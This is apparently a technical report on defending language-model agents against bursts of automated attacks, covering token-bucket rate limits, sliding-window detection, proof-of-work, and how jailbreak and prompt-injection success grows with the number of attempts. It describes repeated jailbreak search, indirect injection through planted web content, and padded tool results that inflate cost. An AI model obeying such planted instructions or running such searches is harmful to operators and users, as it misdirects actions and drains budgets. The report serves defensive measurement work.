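# Rate limits, burst detection and proof-of-work challenges against automated attacks on language-model agents

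## Bursts of adversarial requests and the three controls against them

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as search, code or payments, over several steps. In response to one message, a shop's agent might look up an order, check the refund policy and send money back. Most agents take requests over a network, where a program can send them much faster than a person can. An adversarial burst is a large number of automated requests sent in a short time to make an agent misbehave, to copy it or to exhaust its resources.

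Operators can use three controls against bursts of adversarial requests. Token-bucket rate limits cap how fast a client may send requests, anomaly detection over a sliding window flags unusual patterns in recent traffic, and proof-of-work challenges make a client perform a computation before the agent will answer. These controls can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets or increase the computation each attempt requires, but they don't make the model harder to fool.

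### How one request becomes many calls

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request, and other agents work in much the same way. Ordinary software around the model combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends this prompt to the model. The model reads the prompt as tokens (pieces of text, each with a number in the model's vocabulary) and produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, so a counter of incoming user messages may record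 one request when the operator pays for hundreds of calls.

The operator also cannot tell how many calls a request will lead to when it arrives. In one test in *OverServe* (2026), an agent had a tool that accurately reported whether a background job had finished. When the job's data did not change, the agent made 5 calls. With the same prompt and tool but constantly updating data, it kept checking until it hit the run's cap at 40 calls. The test covered only a handful of runs with one model, Qwen, but it shows that the number of calls can depend on conditions outside the request.

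The bill grows faster than the number of calls, because each call rereads everything that came before. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the arithmetic. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more, then k calls to the model read

k × P + (k(k − 1) / 2) × T

tokens in total. Take a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each. Five calls read 20,000 tokens and forty calls read 860,000, so eight times the calls make 43 times the input. Caching softens this a good deal: a provider can reuse its earlier computation when the new prompt begins with the old one unchanged, and then, as Bolin explains, the work of running the model grows in a straight line and not with the square. The cached tokens still appear on the bill, though at a lower price.

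### What a burst is for

One aim of these bursts is to find a prompt that makes the agent do something its operator forbids, such as paying out a refund that nobody is owed. The attacker has a program try one wording after another. Because models are not deterministic, a prompt that fails now may succeed in a minute, and the chance of at least one success rises with every attempt. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) list this randomness among the differences between attacks on language models and older attacks on databases, where the same input gives the same outcome. They also observe that any particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness persists. An attacker who wants lasting access therefore has to keep searching.

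Attackers who want to copy a model instead collect its answers in bulk, usually as training data for another model, and no single answer matters much. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three campaigns against its Claude models generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Using many accounts that look independent is called a Sybil attack, and it is the standard way around any control that treats each account separately.

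The third aim is to exhaust the agent's capacity or the operator's budget. A flood of requests can make an agent unavailable to other users, or it can run up the bill if the operator pays a provider for each token, which security researchers call denial of wallet. The content of the requests hardly matters to such an attacker. Their number hardly matters either, because a few requests that each trigger a long chain of calls work as well as many small ones.

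OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of security risks. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers both model copying and resource exhaustion, because both depend on an application that lets users run the model without restraint. Prompt injection, the entry closest to the search for a working prompt, is listed separately and ranks first. It kept that rank in the August 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than incident counts.

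The three aims call for limits in different units. Suppose an operator allows each account 100 requests a day. Copying through one account is then impractical, because collecting a million answers would take 27 years. Searching may still be practical. If one wording in fifty works, 100 tries will usually include a success, so the attacker can finish within a day. The operator can't tell how well the limit protects against exhaustion without knowing whether a request triggers 5 calls or 40.

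### Attackers who send no requests

Everything so far assumes that the attacker is a client of the agent. Brodt and colleagues call hostile prompts from such a client direct prompt injection, and anyone who can type into the agent can attempt it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation and waits for an agent to retrieve them. The user is then the victim, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent opens it, with no further effort from the attacker.

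In this attack, the incoming requests are ordinary ones, made by honest people at an ordinary pace. A rate limit would count the victims' requests, and a proof-of-work challenge would make the victims do the computing. A detector that examines only incoming requests would find no sign of the attack, but one that also records what the agent does afterwards might.

Planted content can run up an agent's bill as well as misdirect it. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only what one remote tool returns. The tool returns a plausible but heavily padded result and suggests another call. The agent's software keeps that result in the prompt, so the victim pays for the padding on every later call. Across 243 runs with six model families, a session's total input reached up to 14,293 times the input of its first call. That ratio overstates the attack, because a first call can be very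 short and benign sessions also process their history again on each call. Dollar costs are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive session cost $3.40, which is 136 times the maximum of $0.025 for benign sessions. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports that malicious tools raised the cost per query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed the user's task correctly, which gives the user little reason to complain. Its tests ran in an emulator with canned tool results, so the figure may not carry over to real deployments.

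Defences against this have to sit inside the loop, so an operator who installs all three controls at the entrance still needs a budget inside it. Zhang and colleagues check four quantities before a tool result goes back to the model: the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of further calls and the money spent so far. How the budget is set also affects honest users. Under a flat cap of $0.10 a session, an agent finished 13 of 24 legitimate workflows; when the software released more money as the task progressed, it finished 22. Few developers seem to have built such defences. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and found visible safeguards in 71.

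### What each control raises

A token bucket refills at a steady rate r up to a maximum of B units. Each request removes one or more units, and the limiter refuses requests when the bucket is empty. This slows attacks because a search that needs 10,000 tries must wait for the bucket to gain at least 10,000 units, less any it held at the start, however fast the attacker's machines are.

Anomaly detection over a sliding window compares requests from a recent period, such as the last ten minutes, with normal traffic. The window moves with the clock, so the count never resets at a fixed time. This detection makes the operator more likely to notice an attacker, even one who stays under every rate limit but sends a hundred versions of the same odd question.

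A proof-of-work challenge requires the client to prove that it has done a set amount of computation. The proof takes a lot of computation to produce but little to check. The challenge increases the computation needed per request, which burdens an attacker, who must do the work for every attempt, more than an honest user, who does it a few times a day.

"Token" can mean either a piece of text processed by a language model or a unit of allowance in a token bucket. Anthropic's documentation page *Rate limits* uses both senses. It describes limits on input and output tokens per minute, which the company enforces with "the token bucket algorithm". For the model Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest allowance in its tables is 4,000 requests and 2,000,000 input tokens a minute, so a "token" in the bucket could stand for a whole request under one limit and a fragment of a word under the other. From here on,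 this report calls the unit in the bucket a permit and uses "token" only for a piece of text, except in the name "token bucket".

### Where the controls come from

The token bucket comes from traffic shaping in computer networks, where engineers used its steady refill to let a sender transmit a short burst of packets without exceeding an agreed average rate. Web services later adopted it to limit requests, and *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) names Amazon's API Gateway and the payments company Stripe among the users of token buckets. The method suits agents somewhat less well because, unlike the size of a packet, the resources an agent will use to handle a request aren't known when it arrives.

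Anomaly detection comes from intrusion detection. Since the 1980s, security researchers have compared records of a computer's activity with a profile of its normal use, hoping that a break-in would stand out. OWASP draws directly on this method when it advises logging resource consumption in language-model applications and responding to unusual patterns. The method assumes that an attack looks different from ordinary use.

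Proof of work was first proposed as a defense against junk email, in Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). They did not want to charge money for email, since a note between friends should not cost as much as a stamp, so they proposed that the sender's computer evaluate a "pricing function" for each message. The function must take moderate effort to compute, and a thousand evaluations must take about a thousand times as much work as one. The recipient must also be able to check the result easily; in their example, the sender works for 10 seconds and the check takes a hundredth of a second. To accommodate mail that people want, each user could keep a list of frequent correspondents who skip the computation, and a central authority could hold a secret shortcut that made the function easy to evaluate for approved bulk mailings.

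In their abstract, Dwork and Naor present their method as a way to control access to any shared resource, not only email. Their introduction gives the aim as to "restrain, but not prohibit" use of the resource, which is also what the operator of a public agent wants. Later researchers proposed using proof of work to meter visits to websites, weaken denial-of-service attacks and limit the rate of network connections. Laurie and Clayton (2004) list these proposals in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, but their own subject is email. They conclude that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many honest senders.

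## Estimating how many attempts an attacker needs

An operator judging a request limit needs to know how the attacker's chance of success grows with the attempt budget N, the number of tries the attacker can make at one goal within the time and money available. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR@N), the share of harmful goals the attacker reaches at least once within N attempts. For a shop's agent, one goal might be to get an undeserved refund and another to learn another customer's home address.

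### If every attempt had the same chance

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A tester can easily miss this weakness, because a test of 100 attempts will show no success about 90% of the time. The same formula makes limits look very effective, because an attacker held to 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of success and one held to 10 has only a 1% chance.

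In published tests on agents, attackers' success grows more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of working. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within 10 attempts and 63% of the time within 100. An equal chance of 4.7% on every attempt would give 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's much lower figures for the newer Claude Opus 5, which are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, against 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even over 15 attempts, growth for Opus 5 is slower than an equal chance on every attempt would predict, which is about 3%. The Opus 5 benchmark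 uses indirect prompt injections, so its figures are a guide to how success grows with repeated attempts but a poor guide to how often a client sending prompts directly to the agent would succeed.

### Why success slows down

The most likely reason for the gap is that some goals are far easier than others. Suppose half the goals an attacker tries against an agent are easy, with a success probability of 0.1 per attempt, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.0001. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has reached nearly all the easy goals and 1% of the hard ones, so ASR@100 is 50.5%. The average chance per attempt is 5%, and if every goal had that chance, ASR@100 would be 99.4%. Nearly all the remaining goals are hard, so the success rate rises to only 55% after a thousand attempts per goal and 82% after ten thousand.

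For a given average chance of success per attempt, the equal-chances formula gives the highest ASR@N that independent attempts can reach, because differences in difficulty between goals can only lower it. An operator who knows only a single-attempt rate can therefore use the formula to calculate a ceiling. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. At that rate, a thousand attempts would reach at most 39% of goals, provided that the attacker learns nothing from its failures. The rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, which puts the ceiling at a thousand attempts too close to 100% to be useful.

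When goals have many levels of difficulty instead of two, the share still unreached can follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed repeated attempts to jailbreak seven models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the equal-chances formula predicts. For most of the models, though, the average over all requests followed a power law.

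Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this depends on how common very hard goals are. If the density of goals with success chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, then the share of unreached goals falls as N^(−b) for large N, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. A smaller b means that more goals have a success chance near zero, so the attacker progresses more slowly. Llama 3 8B, one of the seven models, was an exception consistent with this explanation. Success rose faster than a power law because attackers eventually got through on every request, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

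The jailbreak data behind this analysis came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which reported success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that strong attacks can make success on a weaker model rise faster with the number of attempts than any power law, while success on a stronger model still followed one.

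### Predicting a large budget from a small test

Few operators can afford 10,000 attempts at every goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the far end of the curve from a short test. They assume that the success chances of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

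p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A small α puts many goals close to zero, and a large β makes easy goals rare. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker has not reached. That share is exactly B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the Beta function. For large N it simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C depends only on α and β. Ten times as many attempts therefore leave 10^(−α) of the unreached goals still unreached. In the experiments, α ran from 0.15 to 1.44. At 0.15, 71% of the remaining goals survive a tenfold increase in attempts, and at 1.44 fewer than 4% do. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, which contradicts their own formula.)

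To estimate α, the tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The test also measures ASR@n directly, which removes the need to know C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, because it starts from a measured point and uses the model only for the slope. Solved for N, it gives the number of attempts that an attacker needs to reach a share τ of the goals:

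N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

The test used the same 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attackers, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which are programs that decide whether an answer counts as a success. For each of the twelve combinations, every request was attempted 10,000 times. ASR@1000 was then predicted from 100 of those attempts per request, drawn at random, and compared with the full data. The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the equal-chances formula, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because if none of the 100 attempts at a request succeed, it predicts that no later attempt will either.

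The paper reports its accuracy inconsistently. The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 points and an improvement of 86.2%, while the introduction gives 1.25 points and 89.6%. The twelve errors in the results table average 1.66 points, which supports using the abstract's figure. The largest error was 6.05 points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% and a measured rate of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so a defender relying on them would usually underestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues list this bias as an open problem.

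The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests succeeded on almost every attempt or almost none. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found the same problem in separate data and had to add a group of goals with zero chance of success. Feng and colleagues also describe this extension. If a share π of the goals can never be achieved, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π however many attempts the attacker makes.

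### What a tenfold cut is worth

Suppose a test with 100 attempts per goal gives an ASR@100 of 31% and an α of 0.4. The anchored estimator then gives an ASR of 73% at 1,000 attempts and 89% at 10,000. If an operator slows the attack tenfold, from 10,000 attempts to 1,000, the attacker would still succeed on almost three quarters of the goals.

The approximation is somewhat too high in this example because it is accurate only when n is much larger than β. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 must have β of about 66 to reach 31% at 100 attempts, and the exact formula then gives 67% and 87%. The exact formula also works below 100 attempts, where the anchored estimator fails.

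| Attempts per goal | Equal chances | Anchored estimator | Exact Beta formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | not usable | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.6% | not usable | 5.5% |
| 100 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 73% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 87% |

How much a tighter limit helps depends on how many attempts it still allows. By the exact formula, going from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 lowers the attacker's success rate by about 20 percentage points, while going from 100 to 10 cuts it by more than four fifths. For this agent, a limit in the thousands would mostly delay the attacker, so preventing most attacks would take a limit near ten, if honest users can work within it.

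### How far the assumptions hold

The calculations above assume independent attempts, and some evidence suggests this is nearly true. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sent repeated prompt injections to tool-using agents built on open-weight models. The results varied 1.24 times as much as they would if attempts were independent. Success reached 99.6% after 10 attempts in the main estimate and 93.6% when the attacker only resent one prompt, so repeating the same text is somewhat less effective. But these agents obeyed about half of the injections on the first try. The result may not carry over to an agent that obeys one injection in a thousand, where consistent refusal of a single prompt could account for a long run of failed attempts.

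The assumption of a fixed attacker is much weaker. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of them. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The ceiling from the equal-chances formula helps separate the effect of revision from the effect of more tries. Against GPT-5.5, success started at 0.49%, and 64 independent attempts at that rate would succeed on at most 27% of the tasks. The actual rate was more than twice that, so revision must have raised the chance of success per attempt. Against Sonnet 5, success started at 2.05% and ended far below the ceiling of 73%, so that result alone does not prove that revision helped.

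A curve fitted to a fixed set of prompts can therefore badly understate the danger. Operators can correct this by letting the test attacker revise its prompts too and measuring whole searches, from first prompt to last. Feng's model doesn't describe such searches, because the tenth attempt in a search is better informed than the first. The ASR measured at each budget is still valid, but extrapolating beyond the longest search becomes a guess.

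These estimates also depend on counting successes correctly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, its mistakes add up over many attempts by the same formula as an attacker's successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that over 50 attempts such a judge would report success on 39.5% of goals against a model that never gave a harmful answer. They also asked Llama 2 to respond 100 times to each of 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model given written criteria, and about 42% in an informal review by one of the researchers.

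*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to attacks and found them little better than chance. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench judge's accuracy fell as low as 45% in a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. Feng and colleagues used that judge and that model in part of their experiment. Their small prediction error means they can forecast how many goals a judge will flag, but that number may differ a good deal from how many goals an attacker reaches. False alarms also distort the slope and push the estimate of α up, because a constant error rate on every goal makes the hardest goals look reachable.

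Judging errors explain only part of the effect of repetition. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected for false alarms and still found that repeated attempts succeeded well above the single-attempt rate. Tests on agents can avoid much of the problem by checking the record for an action, such as issuing a refund, instead of interpreting whether an answer is harmful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counts a success only when the agent calls the tool the attacker asked for and includes the attacker's text in the call.

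### Measuring one's own agent

An operator can get these numbers from a test environment that uses the deployed model, instructions and safeguards, but with dummy accounts and no real money. The rate limits should be off during the test, since its purpose is to find out how strict they need to be.

1. **List the goals and define success for each as an event.** "The agent refunds more than the customer paid" works better than "the agent behaves badly about refunds". The list should cover each kind of work that the agent does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment in 200 attempts, while against an agent that operates a graphical interface they succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An average of the two would describe neither. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer at the attacker's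 request on 81.43% of the tasks that called for one, but changed something in an application on only 28.52% of the tasks that called for that.

2. **Run an attacker that revises its prompts, and a plain baseline beside it.** The baseline sends the unmodified request the same number of times, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, so that the operator can tell the effect of clever wording from the effect of persistence. The log should keep every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries. It should also count the requests in each attempt, because a conversation of five messages is one attempt but five requests to a rate limiter.

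3. **Spread the attempts over many goals first.** With 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 2.98 points from 80 goals with 10 attempts each. Forty goals with 20 attempts each gave 3.46 points, and 159 goals with 5 each gave 3.42. After this first round, the remaining attempts should go mainly to the goals that have not yet fallen. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the hardest goals deserve the most samples when the aim is to predict success at large N. The fitting method accepts different numbers of attempts for different goals, but the anchor, ASR@n, must use a number that every goal received.

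4. **Check the judge, if the goals need one.** People label a sample of answers, drawn from the attacks themselves and not from ordinary traffic. From these labels the operator estimates the judge's true-positive rate and false-positive rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. The corrected share of harmful answers is then (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). If a judge flags 3% of answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the true share is about 2.2%. This correction applies to single answers. For ASR@N, *A Coin Flip for Safety* advises collecting several flagged answers per goal before counting the goal as reached.

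5. **Fit α for the baseline and test the fit.** The operator can fit the model to the first half of the attempts and see whether it predicts the success rate for all of them. If it predicts too many successes, some goals may be out of reach and the model needs a share π for them. The estimate should come with a range. In the example with an ASR@100 of 31%, an α anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 gives an ASR between 83% and 93% at 10,000 attempts. For the attacker that revises its prompts, the operator should report the measured curve and stop where the data stop.

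6. **Treat a zero as an upper bound.** If n independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but it is compatible with success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Likewise, 100 failed attempts at a single goal leave room for a chance of 3% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with another 100 attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

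7. **Compare the curve with what the limits allow.** A token bucket allows at most B + r × t requests in a time t, and an attacker with several accounts gets that many from each. Dividing by the requests per attempt gives N, and the curve gives the success rate at that N. For the most damaging goals, the operator should look at each goal's own success rate and not only at the average, because an attacker who wants refunds doesn't care how well the agent protects addresses. A new model, a new tool or a change to the standing instructions can move the whole curve, so each of them calls for a fresh measurement.

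## Setting a token-bucket limit

A token bucket that holds B tokens and refills at rate r allows at most B + r × t attempts in time t. This bound follows from how the limiter works, and an operator who understands the derivation can see whether to change B or r, and what the bucket leaves unprotected at any setting.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The limiter keeps two numbers for each client: the permits left and the time of the last update. A new client starts with B permits. When a request costing c permits arrives, the limiter runs these steps:

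```
permits = min(B, permits + r × (now − last_update))
last_update = now
if permits ≥ c:
    permits = permits − c
    accept the request
else:
    refuse it and report the wait: (c − permits) / r
```

The limiter calculates the refill from the elapsed time whenever a request arrives, so no background process has to fill the bucket. The bucket's capacity, B, must be at least the number of bucket tokens that the largest request uses, or the limiter will always reject that request.

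Now take any stretch of time T. The bucket holds at most B permits at the start. The refill adds at most r × T more, and less if the bucket is full for part of the time. Since the balance never drops below zero, the client cannot spend more than the sum of the two:

permits spent in time T ≤ B + r × T

A client reaches this maximum by emptying a full bucket and then using each permit as it arrives. The bound holds for every interval of length T, whenever it begins. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) uses the same expression to define how much a rate-limited attacker can send.

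Suppose the shop gives each account a bucket with B = 20 and r = 10 a minute, and each message uses one permit. A customer can send 20 messages in quick succession and then one every six seconds, so few people would notice the limit. But one account can send 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 messages in an hour and 20 + 10 × 1,440 = 14,420 in a day. If the agent is the one from the earlier example, with an ASR@100 of 31%, then by the exact Beta formula an attacker would reach 61% of goals with 620 attempts at each and 88% with 14,420.

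A per-minute limit therefore needs a daily cap beside it. The cap can be a second bucket with a slower refill, as long as the limiter checks that both buckets hold enough permits before it takes any from either. If the second bucket has B = 100 and r = 100 a day, a client can send 200 requests in its first 24 hours, because the full bucket comes on top of the day's refill. To hold every 24-hour period to 100 requests, B and one day's refill must add up to 100, for example B = 40 and r = 60 a day. A client that has used up the 40 then gets a new permit every 24 minutes.

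The capacity B should be based on the largest burst that honest customers send, and the daily total on both the attack curve and honest daily use. If some customers need 300 messages a day, a bucket that allows this can't limit an attacker to 100, so the attacker's most damaging goals need another control.

The bucket size B sometimes matters more than the refill rate r. Sun and Xiao study an attack on a cache shared between customers that needs a tight burst of requests but has a low average rate. Lowering B could break up the burst, while lowering r would do little. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which amounts to a very small B.

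### Fixed windows and sliding counters

The simplest alternative to a token bucket is a fixed window, which counts requests in each clock minute or calendar day and resets the count at the boundary. Guan points out that a fixed window can let through twice the limit around a reset. For example, a cap of 100 requests a day that resets at midnight allows 100 at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01.

A limiter can avoid this by storing the time of every request and counting those in the last minute or day. The count is exact, but storing the times takes more memory. Guan estimates that it would take 800 MB for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, compared with 16 MB for token buckets.

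Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, found a cheaper approximation. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains that the limiter keeps only the counts for the current and the previous window, and assumes that the previous window's requests were evenly spread. Suppose the limit is 50 a minute, a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute, and it has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is

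42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

and the client has almost reached its limit. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the limiter wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of requests. Three sources got through while exceeding the limit, each by less than 15%.

That accuracy depends on ordinary traffic. If a client sends its whole allowance at the end of one minute, the estimate falls steadily during the next minute even though the true count has not changed. The limiter therefore lets more requests through, and in the worst case nearly twice the limit passes within one minute. A token bucket whose capacity equals the limit has the same worst case, as the bound shows. The table compares the methods for a nominal limit of 100 requests a minute.

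| Limiter | Most requests at once | Most in any minute | Memory per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200, across a boundary | 200 | 16 bytes |
| Log of request times | 100 | 100 | 800 bytes |
| Sliding counter | 100 | almost 200 | two numbers |
| Token bucket, B = 100, r = 100 a minute | 100 | 200 | 16 bytes |
| Token bucket, B = 20, r = 80 a minute | 20 | 100 | 16 bytes |

Guan chooses the log for its precision. The last row shows that a bucket can guarantee the same ceiling with one-fiftieth of the memory, if honest clients can manage with smaller bursts.

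Long windows also harm honest users. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes this problem at Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates that many websites use for encryption. Most of its limits covered a week, so a user whose software repeated one request could use up the whole allowance in moments and then be unable to get a certificate for days. In 2022, Let's Encrypt changed one of these limits so that users regained requests gradually, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days.

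Let's Encrypt later moved to the Generic Cell Rate Algorithm, a method from telephone networks that enforces the same kind of limit as a token bucket but stores a single time for each client, in effect the time when the bucket would be full again. With B = 20 and r = 10 a minute, each accepted request moves that time six seconds later, or to six seconds from now if the bucket is already full. The limiter refuses any request that would push that time more than two minutes ahead of the clock. Frank reports that the system came to hold over 30 million of these times with no noticeable slowdown, so an operator can keep several buckets per client.

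### What holds a bucket

A bucket tied to a network address works even before a client has logged in. But Giotsas and Fayed warn in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address, the older and still common type, may now represent hundreds or thousands of people, because internet providers and proxy services put many customers behind one address. If 1,000 people shared the bucket that allows 620 requests an hour, each would get less than one request an hour. An address bucket therefore has to be large, so it can stop a flood of requests but not an automated search for an attack that works.

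A bucket tied to an account can be much smaller, and the attack curve applies to it directly. Its weakness is that an attacker can open ten accounts to get ten buckets, which is called a Sybil attack. Let's Encrypt faced this problem from the start because it gave certificates to anyone without checking even an email address. It tied its main limit to the registered domain, such as example.co.uk, because domains cost money and new ones are in limited supply. A shop could similarly tie a refund bucket to the order number, since every order costs money.

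Model providers, including Anthropic, usually tie limits to an organisation. OpenAI's *Rate limits* page states that its limits apply to organisations and projects but not to individual users. If a shop builds its agent on such a service, all its customers draw on the same bucket. One attacker can use up the allowance for everybody, and the provider's limiter will register only heavy use by the shop, so the shop has to keep its own bucket for each customer. OpenAI also advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

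Anthropic also lets an organisation divide its allowance among workspaces. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. A shop that puts its public agent in a separate workspace can keep an attack on that agent from stopping its internal tools.

Session buckets limit the length of a chain of calls, but they don't limit an attacker's search for a working prompt, because each new session starts with a full bucket. A tool bucket limits an action wherever the instruction came from. If the agent can issue at most two refunds a day per account, an attacker who finds a working prompt can use it only twice a day on each account, and the same limit applies to hostile text in a web page. The tool bucket doesn't limit the search either, since most failed attempts never reach the refund tool.

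The shop might combine a large bucket for each address, a small one for each account and a very small one for refunds. It would accept a request only if every bucket that applies holds enough permits.

### What a request costs

Deducting one permit per request is easy to explain and suits a limit on searching, where each attempt takes one or a few requests. To guard against resource exhaustion, an operator can instead deduct permits based on tokens or tool calls used, but then the limiter cannot calculate the full deduction until the agent has finished.

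Providers handle this uncertainty differently. Databricks, a data and AI company, reserves the maximum output the client requests and credits back the unused part. Anthropic estimates the input when a request starts, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. OpenAI counts either the client's stated maximum or an estimate based on the text's length against the limit, whichever is larger. Routinely stating a generous maximum therefore uses up a client's OpenAI allowance faster, reduces its Databricks allowance only while a request runs, and doesn't affect its Anthropic allowance.

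An operator who cannot estimate the price at all can accept a request whenever the balance is above zero, subtract the true cost afterwards and let the balance go negative. The client then waits until the refill has paid off the debt. This weakens the guarantee by the largest debt a client can run up. If each request costs at most m permits and the client may have at most q requests running at once, the bound becomes

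permits spent in time T ≤ B + r × T + q × m

If each model call uses one permit, each request is capped at 40 calls and two requests can run at once, the extra term is 80 permits. Without a cap on calls or on simultaneous requests, the term has no upper bound. Guan describes a limiter for simultaneous requests that adds an entry when a request starts and deletes it when the request ends. It also removes old entries after a timeout, in case a server crashed before deleting them.

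Whether a limit counts cached tokens makes a large difference for agents. Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache towards its main input limit, so a customer with a limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute and 80% of its input in the cache can process 10,000,000. SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, the documentation for the Grok models, states that cached tokens do count towards its limit. In the earlier example of a task with forty calls, only 41,000 of the 860,000 input tokens are new. If caching works perfectly, Anthropic counts 41,000 tokens towards the limit and SpaceXSI counts all 860,000, 21 times as many.

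Anthropic's rule tracks computing use more closely and restricts legitimate agents with long tasks less. An operator who copies it should set a separate limit on the number of calls, because a runaway chain that mostly rereads its own history will barely count toward the token limit.

Tool calls can cost extra. SpaceXSI charges $5 per 1,000 web searches on top of the token charges, and the model determines how many searches to run. An operator could therefore define a permit as a fixed sum of money and charge model calls and tool calls to one bucket. This protects the budget well, but short attack prompts cost little, so a separate bucket should still limit the number of attempts.

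### Charging more for refused requests

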